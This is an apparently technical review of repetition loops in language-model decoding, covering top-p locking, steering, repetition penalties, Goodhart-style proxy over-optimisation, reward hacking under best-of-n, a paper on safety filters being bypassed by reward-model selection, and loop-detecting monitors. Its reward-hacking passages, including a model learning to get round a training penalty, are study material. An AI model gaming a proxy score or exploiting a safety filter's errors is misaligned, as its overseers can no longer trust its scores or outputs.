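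A lock isn't necessary for a loop to outlast the length limit. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists. With its recommended settings, 59 looped to the limit of 3,000 tokens. When they kept the temperature of 0.6 but removed top-p and top-k, 53 still did. At temperature 1 without truncation, the number fell to 24. For this model, the low temperature mattered more than the lock itself. (A low temperature also makes locking easier. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a q of 0.823 is enough to guarantee a lock at π = 0.9.)

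### What steering does to the lock

Chen and Wang don't discuss steering, but their result extends to it in a few lines. Suppose a program adds a bonus b to the logit of the loop token alone, before top-p. The token's new probability is

q′ = q · eᵇ / (q · eᵇ + 1 − q), so logit(q′) = logit(q) + b.

The position is locked when q′ is at least π, which means when

q ≥ σ(logit(π) − b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a logit back into a probability. For π = 0.9, logit(π) is 2.2. A bonus of 2 leaves 0.2, and σ(0.2) is 0.55.

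| Bonus b | Probability at which the position locks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.06 |

With a bonus of 5, a token that the unsteered model would choose one time in sixteen becomes the only token left after top-p. Under centroid steering, the bonus is λ times the token's similarity to the centroid, so λ = 10 and a similarity of 0.5 give a bonus of 5. If the program applies top-p before adding the bonus, a token still needs an unsteered probability of 0.90 to be the only one left.

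In practice the rival tokens get bonuses too. If B is the average of e^b(v) over all rivals v, weighted by their probabilities, then the loop token's effective bonus is b − ln B, which replaces b in the formula. If every token gets the same bonus, the effective bonus is zero and the threshold returns to 0.90. If the loop token gets 2 and so do rivals that hold half of the remaining probability, the effective bonus is 0.57 and the threshold is 0.84. If all the rivals get 4 and the loop token gets only 2, the threshold rises to 0.985, so steering makes escape easier.

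Steering therefore strengthens some loops more than others. In "the sea is the sea is", the bonus helps keep "sea" in place, but at "the" and "is" it favours any topic word that could replace them, which may break the loop. A loop made only of topic words has no such weak points. The token closest to the centroid is the worst case, because no other token can have a larger bonus.

### A centroid that follows the text

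A fixed centroid gives a word the same bonus at the thousandth token as at the tenth. Self-reinforcement can still raise the word's probability, but the bonus doesn't add to the feedback. If a designer instead recomputes the centroid from the text being written, for example to keep a story consistent, the bonus grows as the text repeats itself.

Suppose the first 100 words of a text have an average vector of length 0.3, at right angles to the vector of "latte", which has length 1. If the text then repeats "latte" n times, the word's similarity to the centroid of the whole text becomes n/√(30² + n²). With λ = 5 and no bonus for rivals, the lock threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.65 after 10 copies, to 0.21 after 30 and to 0.07 after 100. Meanwhile, the model's own probability for "latte" rises.

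A recomputed centroid also has no fixed topic, so it rewards whatever the text happened to dwell on first. Du and Tanaka-Ishii, in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, study this kind of feedback in a simple mathematical model. A point moves around a plane, and each step pulls it left or right at random, with a bias towards the side where it has been on average so far. Above a critical temperature the point visits both sides, but below it the point ends up confined to one.

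A version with a single number shows why. Each step is +1 or −1, and m is the average of all steps so far. The next step is +1 with probability proportional to e^(m/T) and −1 with probability proportional to e^(−m/T), so its expected value is tanh(m/T), which is close to m/T when m is small. If T is above 1, the next step is on average closer to zero than m, so an early bias fades. If T is below 1 and m is small, the next step is on average further from zero than m, so the bias grows.

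At T = 0.5, a small bias roughly doubles whenever the text doubles in length, until about 98% of the steps go the same way. At T = 2, the bias halves whenever the text becomes four times as long. The direction is random and mostly set in the first few steps, because each later step moves the average less. For the same reason, once a long text leans one way, a run of opposite steps barely changes the average.

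Steering toward a recomputed centroid has the same form. Suppose two equally likely words have the values +1 and −1, and the proxy is the dot product with the running average m. With steering strength λ, the reweighting rule gives an expected next value of tanh(λm), so λ acts as 1/T and its critical value is 1. With cosine similarity, no steering strength is safe in this example, because cosine ignores the average's length and even the slightest imbalance between the two words produces the full bonus. These predictions come from a two-word model, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii stress that their own version is also only a qualitative picture of a Transformer's behaviour.

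### Collapse at constant entropy

Du and Tanaka-Ishii tested whether a program can prevent collapse by keeping the next-token distribution from becoming too narrow. They adjusted the temperature at every step so that the entropy stayed at a chosen value. In their main experiments, they gave Qwen3-4B-Base the first 1,000 tokens of a text on the philosopher Martin Heidegger and had it generate 1,000 more.

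Collapse still occurred when the chosen entropy was too low. At 1.0 nats, only about 5% of the continuations avoided it. At 2.0 nats, which corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens, exact loops were less common, but the text could still repeat itself with small variations. In one example of this soft collapse, the text describes nearly every idea in turn as "a fundamental aspect of Dasein's being" (Dasein is Heidegger's word for human existence), with one term changed each time. Another keeps rearranging phrases about being in the world without adding anything.

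Locking can't explain the result at 1.0 nats if the program applied top-p after adjusting the temperature. The experiment limited the choice to 50 candidates, and if one of them has a probability of at least 0.9, the entropy can't exceed 0.71 nats. So every step offered at least two tokens, yet nearly all of the texts collapsed. Most of the options can lead back to the same subject even when the decoder has a choice at every step.

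Their remedy weakens the influence of earlier text. A Transformer stores vectors for every earlier token and uses them to process later tokens. The method looks for directions in which these vectors barely change from one token to the next, and shrinks the vectors along the most persistent of these directions. In the one-number model above, this would correspond to pulling m slightly towards zero at every step.

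At temperature 0.7, damping raised the share of texts that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%. At a constant entropy of 1.0 nats, the share rose from 5% to 33%. Damping random directions worked less well, so persistence seems to be the right target. These main figures come from one prompt and rely on a definition of collapse based on the correlation dimension, a geometric measure that could also be used for monitoring. Du and Tanaka-Ishii report similar improvements in that measure on 60 other texts and two instruction-tuned models.

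At temperature 1.0, damping raised the share of 4,000-token continuations that avoided collapse from 6% to 99%, but avoiding collapse didn't make the texts informative. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, gave the surviving damped texts an average of only 2.8 out of 10 for introducing new content, while a DeepSeek model gave them 6.4. Each judge scored the undamped texts that survived at temperature 1.2 about the same as the damped ones, so damping did no visible harm.

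### Penalties that stop growing and penalties that don't

The usual remedy for loops is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already occurred. In the lock formula, a penalty is a bonus with the opposite sign. With top-p at 0.9, a penalty of 1 on the loop token guarantees a lock once q reaches 0.961, and a penalty of 3 does so once q reaches 0.9945. Penalties on rival tokens can only make the lock happen sooner. Self-reinforcement often pushes q above these values, so a penalty with a fixed maximum only delays the lock. A penalty that keeps growing eventually exceeds the loop token's logit advantage, as long as tokens that have not yet occurred keep some minimum probability.

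Chen and Wang tested presence penalties, which subtract the same amount however often a token has occurred, and frequency penalties, which grow with each occurrence. The ranges cover all eleven models.

| Top-p 0.9 with | Penalty during a loop | Spans still locked at the end |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | none | 71–100% |
| presence penalty of 1.0 | constant | 19–100% |
| frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | capped | 15–99% |
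| frequency penalty, whole text | keeps growing | 0% |

A frequency penalty over the whole text is effective, but it also penalises the commas and quotation marks that a table or list needs. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B produced 66.1% of the requested list items without such a penalty and 43.3% with it.

Steering offsets at least part of any penalty on the words it favours. At λ = 10, a word with a similarity of 0.9 to the centroid gets a bonus of 9, so a presence penalty of 1 still leaves a net bonus of 8.

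### The blind spot in DRY

DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") is a sampler popular with people who run models on their own computers. It penalises any token that would continue copying an earlier passage, and the penalty grows with the number of tokens already copied. With the default settings, the penalty for a match of M tokens is 0.8 · 1.75^(M−2) once M is at least 2. In ordinary prose, each repetition of a loop lengthens the match, so the penalty soon becomes very large.

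To protect formatting, DRY restarts its count of matching tokens at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which are common in tables, dialogue and JSON. If the longest stretch of a loop without such a character has g tokens, the match can't exceed g − 1 tokens, however many times the loop repeats. The penalty therefore never exceeds 4.3 for g = 6, or 13.1 for g = 8.

Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at different intervals (g). DRY left 61% of the spans locked at g = 6 but only 0.2% at g = 8. When six models wrote freely with DRY switched on, all 199 loops that occurred had a g of 7 or less.

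The proposed solution, DRY-C, adds a term that counts how often the last 24 tokens have already occurred with the same continuation. Special characters don't reset this count. The penalty is 0.8 at the second occurrence and triples with each further one, reaching 21.6 at the fifth. The count term was also tested without DRY's original penalty. The table gives the combined results for five models, each of which wrote 360 structured texts per setting.

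| Sampler | Texts with a loop, out of 1,800 | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term only | 92 | 1 |

DRY-C doesn't prevent a loop from starting, because it must count a few copies first, but it ended every loop in this test before the limit.

DRY and DRY-C also penalise repetition that a text needs. On two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. The largest drop was for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, from 83.0% to 68.8%. A derivation has to copy expressions from line to line, and DRY starts to penalise this copying after a few tokens. In one case the model correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Accuracy was no higher with DRY-C than with DRY, but using the count term alone brought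 it back to about the level without penalties.

Chen and Wang cite an earlier evaluation by DRY's creator and colleagues, who found practically no loss on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the loss may be smaller for larger models or easier problems. But for reasoning tasks on small models, the count term alone is clearly better. Users who want long lists of different items may prefer DRY-C, which left fewer duplicates.

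### Why a penalty doesn't widen the topic

A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens or phrases that have already occurred, but a topic consists of many different words with similar meanings. When the penalty lowers one word's probability, the lost probability is divided among the other words in proportion to what they already have. Steering has already given most of that probability to words on the same topic, so they also receive most of what the penalized word loses.

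In the example about the sea, "sea" has a probability of 0.68 at λ = 10. A penalty of 3 reduces it to about 0.10, so the text stops repeating "sea" but stays on the same topic. "Boat" rises from 0.18 to 0.52 and "water" from 0.14 to 0.38, while "man" and "price" together stay below 0.01. The average similarity to the centroid falls from 0.82 to 0.68, still far above the 0.28 without steering.

See and colleagues' chatbot had strict controls against repeating words when it listed drinks under strong steering. Chen and Wang found a similar shift in structured texts that contained no verbatim loop. When they replaced DRY with DRY-C, the share of loop-free texts in which more than half the lines were near-copies of earlier ones rose from 8.9% to 12.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 17.8% to 19.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two kinds of repetitive text combined became less common, so the penalty was still useful,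 but some loops had turned into repetition with small variations. When a task required the models to copy a fixed note into every record, they inserted extra spaces into the later copies, so the copies no longer matched.

A penalty that grows each time a word is used would eventually push the text off its topic. With a frequency penalty of 0.5, a word with a steering bonus of 9 must appear 18 times before the penalty cancels the bonus. Every other word on the topic must also be repeated, and by then "the" and "of" would have much larger penalties.

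A model trained with the penalty can over-optimise it. Fan, Ma and Li (2026) report in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* that a model trained with a penalty on frequent tokens switched to rare words. Its penalty score improved while its text became fragmented. They worked with a single model of 1.5 billion parameters. They now apply their correction outside the training objective, where the model can't learn to get around it.

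## What the theory of proxy over-optimisation predicts

Researchers have studied over-optimisation mainly with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Their theory explains why quality can fall while the score rises, and why the score can't be used to detect the fall. But it reduces a text to two numbers, its score and its quality, so it can't explain why an over-optimised text ends in a loop.

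### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018. The table describes each variant roughly as *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) do, and lists its closest counterpart in centroid steering.

| Variant | What goes wrong | In centroid steering |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, so the highest scores are partly luck | Some tokens lie near the centroid by accident |
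| Extremal | Score and quality go together in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Fairly similar replies are relevant, but the most similar ones are lists |
| Causal | Score and quality are correlated, but raising the score doesn't raise the quality | People who listen stay on topic, but staying on topic isn't listening |
| Adversarial | Someone games the score | None, because the decoder follows a fixed formula |

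Regressional Goodhart makes steering less efficient, but with ordinary noise it doesn't make steering harmful. Suppose a text's score is its quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a text with a score x above average then has an expected quality that is above average by

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

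If the two variances are equal, a text that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points better than average. Half of the apparent gain is luck, but a higher score still predicts a better text, however high the score.

Causal Goodhart fits one of See and colleagues' results, that steering a chatbot to stay on people's topic did not make them rate it a better listener. But causal Goodhart predicts wasted effort rather than damage, and Gao and colleagues expect its effect to look much like that of noise.

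Extremal Goodhart is the remaining explanation for the fall. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the system's behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

### Gao's curves

Gao and colleagues measured how answer quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold model's score, which they treated as the true quality.

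The two methods of optimisation were best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n complete answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write higher-scoring answers.

To measure the strength of optimisation, they used KL divergence, the average of ln(p′/p) over texts from the optimised system. Here p′ is the probability of a text under that system and p is its probability under the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence doesn't depend on the proxy. If u is the share of the model's texts that score below the chosen one, u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, where plain sampling has density 1. The log ratio is therefore ln n + (n − 1) · ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n,

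KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-1000 costs about 5.9 nats.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's score set to zero, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the gold scores. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates, the gain would reach zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is slower than for best-of-n.

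Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and its predictions held. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher. The size of the model being optimised made little difference, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak.

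Gao and colleagues attribute the reduction in the slope α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. This is their interpretation of the fitted curves, which they did not test separately.

### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

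Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons from which the proxy learns. In their model, the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t is √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K) and explains the initial rise with the square root of KL. The comparisons impose a second limit, because they cover at most 2M answers and the program knows nothing about the rest. If a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

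σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, with R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) between 0.97 and 0.99 for noise-free labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted equally well. Under either fit, the score improves slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only 40%.

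The limit levels off as K grows but doesn't fall, so it describes what a well-used proxy could achieve rather than the effect of over-optimisation. It is also of little use for a centroid, which isn't learned from preferences. Averaging more texts about coffee would locate the centroid more precisely without making similarity to it a better measure of quality.

### Khalaf's theorem and its limits

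Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that choose among finished texts. Suppose that raising a method's strength, such as n in best-of-n, raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if average true quality is lower at every strength above some threshold than at the threshold itself.

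An invented example shows how little it takes. Let u again be the share of texts with a lower proxy score, and let true quality be u − u¹⁰⁰. Quality then matches the proxy almost exactly for nine texts in ten and drops to zero at the very top. Under best-of-n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), which gives these values:

| n | Average u | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
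| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.09 |

The best n is 10. At n = 100 the whole gain is gone, but a designer who watched only the proxy would see it improve from 0.91 to 0.99.

Khalaf and colleagues claim in their main theorem that, as the method is applied more strongly, average true quality either moves in one direction only or turns exactly once. It can improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem requires true quality to be bounded and the method to shift probability towards higher proxy scores in a regular way. For any two strengths, the ratio of an output's probability under the stronger one to its probability under the weaker one must increase with the proxy score, and so must the rate at which ln p′ changes with θ. They call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but quality rises and then falls in only one of the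 four outcomes it allows.

The theorem as stated is also too broad. Suppose true quality is 2 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 2u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and positive. Under best-of-n, which meets the theorem's conditions, average quality rises from 2.34 at n = 1 to 2.37 at n = 2, falls to 1.93 at n = 30, and rises again to 2.17 at n = 100. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with θ.

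For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true quality has a single peak as a function of u. This is reasonable for topic similarity, where quality plausibly improves up to a moderate level of similarity and then gets worse. Under the same assumption, the conclusion also holds for the centroid rule at a single token, because its exponential weights shift probability in the same regular way as best-of-n. It doesn't automatically hold for a whole steered text, because each choice changes the options at the next step.

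To find the best strength, Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a sample of texts with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to u, and looks for the strength at which the slope of average quality is zero. For best-of-n, this means solving

∫ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true quality and the integral runs from 0 to 1. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n texts and picks one at random with weights exp(λ · score), so it doesn't always take the top scorer.

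One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with true quality set to fall as the proxy score rose among the top scorers. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n, even when the decline affected only the top 5% of responses. Another experiment used small proxy models trained on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Quality often rose and then fell, and tuning kept it near the peak.

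HedgeTune needs true scores as well as the proxy to find the peak. A designer who uses a centroid would first have to collect ratings of texts from people or from a better model. The designer could also use those ratings to find the peak by comparing average quality at several values of λ, which would not depend on the theorem.

### Why a filter may not help

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that filtering out bad texts before choosing the highest-scoring one can fail when the filter makes mistakes. In the paper's setting, a safety model rejects responses that it classes as dangerous, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. If dangerous responses that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extreme reward scores, a dangerous choice becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows, and certain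 in the limit, however rare the filter's mistakes are.

Suppose the proxy wrongly scores 1% of candidates above every legitimate one. Best-of-100 sampling then returns one of these candidates 63% of the time, and best-of-500 does so 99% of the time.

The effect was smaller in real models and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen response was unsafe. When the Beaver reward model ranked the candidates, the share of chosen responses judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%. Both used the same candidates and filter, so the difference came from the ranking.

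They also tested a selection rule that limits how far the choice can move away from the filtered responses. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level than ordinary selection did. With Skywork, the unsafe share was 8.7%, worse than under ordinary selection, because the rule made less use of a ranking that happened to favour safe responses.

The same problem could arise even with a repetition filter. A program that rejected texts with many repeated n-grams and then kept the remaining text nearest the centroid would accept "espresso, latte, tea" and rank it first. Wachi and colleagues' theory covers only independent candidates, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect would be under beam search or token steering.

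### Counting the cost in nats

Best-of-n acts once per text, while steering acts at every token. KL divergence puts the two on one scale, because the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at its steps. At a single step, the reweighting rule makes ln(p′/p) equal to λ · s(w) − ln Z, so

KL = λ · s̄ − ln Z.

In the five-word example about the sea, s̄ is 0.694 and ln Z is 2.545 at λ = 5, so each token adds about 0.93 nats. The last column of the table gives the number of candidates best-of-n needs to reach the same total.

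| λ | Nats per token | Nats per 100 tokens | Candidates for the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 6 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 20 | 2 billion |
| 5 | 0.93 | 93 | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| 10 | 1.82 | 182 | 2 × 10⁷⁹ |

The totals are based on 100 choices like the one in the example. Many tokens in real text are nearly determined by their context and add much less to the total. But even if only one token in four involved such a choice, the total at λ = 5 would be 23 nats, which best-of-n would need about 30 billion candidates to reach.

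Token steering can therefore easily go far beyond the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues tested, so good results with best-of-1000 are no evidence that steering at λ = 5 is safe. Best-of-n also can't make any text more than n times as likely as before, because the density n · uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. In the example, steering at λ = 5 raises the probability of "sea" from 0.05 to 0.35. If the same five words are available at each step, steering makes "sea" ten times in a row about 300 million times as likely.

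A high divergence doesn't mean the text is bad. A program that replaced "sea" with "ocean" throughout a long text could add many nats of divergence without making the text worse. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

A low divergence also doesn't guarantee that the text is good. Holtzman and colleagues found that 0.36% of texts generated with top-p sampling were loops. If a model produces loops at that rate and a proxy ranks them above everything else, best-of-1000 returns a loop 97% of the time, with a divergence of only 5.9 nats.

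Only a very small divergence offers much protection against a loss of quality. If quality is normally distributed under the original model, the inequality in Aouad and colleagues' proof also applies in the other direction, so a divergence of K nats can lower average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. This limit is 0.14 standard deviations for 0.01 nats over a whole text, but 3.4 for best-of-1000 and 13.6 for 93 nats.

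### Heavy-tailed errors

A proxy can fail even under a strict limit on KL divergence if its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still common enough to matter. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the score as the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed, but if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores correspond to lower values of the goal among the top-scoring cases.

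Khalaf and colleagues cite Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) for the related finding that heavy-tailed errors can cause reward hacking in reinforcement learning. That paper's title states that a KL penalty "does not mitigate" the problem. For example, suppose a model's texts score around zero, except for one in 10¹² that gets a score of a million by mistake. If the model learned to write such texts once in a thousand attempts, its average score would rise to about 1,000. Its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.02 nats, and the other 99.9% of its texts would be no better than before.

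This can't happen with cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so changing one text in a thousand can raise the average by at most 0.002. A proxy that adds up similarities over 100 tokens can't exceed 100. The heavy-tailed case therefore doesn't apply directly to centroid steering.

But optimising a bounded score can still reduce quality. In the example with u − u¹⁰⁰, the score never exceeds 1, yet best-of-1000 still loses most of the quality. The result that quality keeps rising with the score under normal noise requires the error to be independent of quality. With a centroid, the two are linked among the highest-scoring texts. These are lists and loops, so the largest errors occur in the worst texts.

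### What the theory leaves open

The usual prediction is that quality rises, peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The likelihood trap follows this pattern. In See and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people's ratings began to fall at the first positive strength tested, λ = 5, which Khalaf and colleagues would class as an immediate decline. There may have been a small peak at an untested strength between λ = 0 and λ = 5.

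Activation steering doesn't always fit the definition of reward hacking, which assumes that the proxy keeps rising. Braun and colleagues' topic score fell at the highest steering strength.

A designer can't use the theory to locate the peak in advance. The constants α and β come from measurements of true quality, so finding the peak involves measuring the quality that the proxy was supposed to replace. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for one reward model from reward models of other sizes, but there is no comparable series of centroids to predict from.

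The curves also don't predict an abrupt collapse. Under the best-of-n formula, going 50% beyond the best distance still leaves three quarters of the maximum gain. Activation steering can ruin a text over a much smaller range, probably because of the exponential weights on each token and the self-reinforcement of repeated phrases, which the curves don't account for.

The theory predicts text that is extreme by the proxy's measure, which need not be repetitive. What the text looks like depends on the proxy's formula, as in the earlier comparison of summed and averaged similarities. For example, Gao and colleagues report that optimising against reward models sometimes produced very long answers where a short one would have been better.

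### Matching human text instead of maximising a score

If quality peaks at a moderate similarity, a program can aim for that value. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, look for the distribution that is closest to the model's own, in KL divergence, among those whose average on each chosen measure equals the average for human text. For a single measure f, the solution is

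q(x) = p(x) · exp(−μ · f(x)) / Z,

where x is a whole text. This has the same form as the reweighting rule, with −μ in place of λ. The difference is that the human average determines the strength. If the model's texts are too similar to the target, the bonus becomes a penalty.

For See and colleagues' chatbot, the target would have been the human average of 0.17. The bot was at 0.14 without steering and 0.44 at λ = 5, so by interpolation a λ of about 0.5 would have been enough.

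Matching also makes the model a better predictor of human writing. Taking logarithms gives ln q − ln p = −μ · f(x) − ln Z. The right-hand side has the same average over human texts as over texts from q, because the averages of f agree. Over texts from q, the left-hand side averages to the KL divergence between q and p, which can't be negative. So the average log-probability of human text rises by that divergence. In practice the gain was small, with the perplexity of human text falling from 23.1 to 22.0 for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia articles.

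Sampling from q exactly would require scoring every possible text, so Ji and colleagues had the model write 25 continuations and picked one at random, weighting each by exp(−μ · f(x)). They used nine measures, including repetition, diversity and the cosine similarity between the continuation and the opening. The table gives some of the results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia. The middle column is the share of tokens that had already occurred among the previous 32, and the last column is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

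| Source | Repeated four-token sequences | Recently used tokens | Similarity to the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.48% | 21.3% | 62.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 60.9% | 65.5% | 60.2 |
| Top-p sampling | 1.19% | 20.0% | 57.3 |
| Contrastive decoding | 1.31% | 28.2% | 68.7 |
| Matching | 0.42% | 22.5% | 62.5 |

Contrastive decoding, a search method that maximises a score of its own, produced text that stayed closer to the opening than human writing does. It also reused more words, and Ji and colleagues found that its longer texts became repetitive in meaning. In pairwise comparisons, annotators judged the matched text more coherent in 48% of cases and the contrastive text in 36%, although the contrastive texts had the higher similarity score. They also judged the matched text more coherent than text from top-p sampling, whose similarity was below the human level, by 66% to 15%.

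These models date from 2019 and 2022, and newer ones may need less correction. The method also requires human texts similar to those the model is meant to write, since an average from encyclopaedia articles would be the wrong target for a chatbot.

A chatbot's replies can match the human average even if many of them are abnormal. If a quarter of the replies had a similarity of 0.68 and the rest had a similarity of 0, the average would equal the human average of 0.17. Choosing the distribution closest to the model's own makes such a mixture unlikely unless the model already tends towards it. Adding the squared similarity as another measure would also control the spread. The method doesn't control measures outside the list. When Ji and colleagues dropped the counts of repeated sequences from their nine measures, the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.42% to 3.57%, even though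 the list still included a measure of diversity.

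## Detecting repetition: which monitors warn before the loop begins

A proxy score can keep rising while a text starts to loop, so a program needs another signal to detect the repetition. A monitor provides one by computing a number at each token as the model writes and raising an alarm when the number crosses a threshold.

Monitors can serve three purposes. Classification sorts finished texts into looping and healthy ones. Detection identifies a loop while it is running, so that the program can end it. Early warning comes before the onset, which is the first token of the first loop, and leaves time to prevent the loop.

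Early warning is the hardest of these because nothing has repeated yet at the onset. If a model writes "The coffee was hot." at token 500 and starts to repeat it at token 505, the onset is token 500. A monitor that reacts to the first repeated word is five tokens late.

### Measuring whether an alarm is early

The most careful comparison is in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test procedure called PREWARN. Three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered each of 3,630 prompts ten times. The prompts came from seven sources and covered mathematics, code, medical reasoning and other tasks. The models sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, and could write up to 4,096 tokens.

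A response counted as looping if it fell into a repetitive pattern that lasted until the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that reached the limit and quoted the words where any loop began. Human reviewers checked these verdicts in the test data. They upheld 97% to 99% of the looping verdicts but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of the confirmed cases, depending on the model. The main test set had 116 looping responses from Apertus (3.2% of its responses), 284 from Llama (7.8%) and 315 from Mistral (8.6%).

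De Negri and colleagues used separate validation data to set each monitor's threshold as low as possible while letting no more than 5% of healthy responses trigger an alarm. They kept this threshold for the test. The 5% is a share of responses, not tokens, so one alarm anywhere in a long healthy response counts the whole response as a false alarm.

Researchers usually evaluate monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen looping response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. A response's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so AUROC doesn't measure whether the warning came before the loop began.

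A monitor can have a high AUROC without warning early. De Negri and colleagues tested a rule based only on response length, which raises an alarm at token 4,096. Its AUROC was at least 0.998 on all three models, because every loop runs to the limit by definition and very few healthy responses do. But by the time the alarm is raised, the loop has already used up all the available space. Accuracy is just as misleading, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 97% of Apertus's responses.

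They also shuffled the token scores of three probes (a kind of monitor explained below) within each response. This left AUROC unchanged but raised the share of first alarms that came before the onset from 24–43% to about 95%. When they kept only the highest score in each response, AUROC was again unchanged, but the share fell to 1% or 2%.

The table gives the share of first alarms that came before the onset, with the median position of the first alarm relative to the onset in brackets. A minus sign means the alarm came before the onset.

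| Monitor | What it reads | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | nothing | 25%* (+985) | 34%* (+632) | 17%* (+1,254) |
| Alarm at the length limit | length | 0% (+3,276) | 0% (+2,958) | 0% (+3,688) |
| Share of repeated n-grams | text | 30% (+148) | 36% (+231) | 20% (+192) |
| Share of recently used tokens | text | 27% (+230) | 36% (+262) | 20% (+301) |
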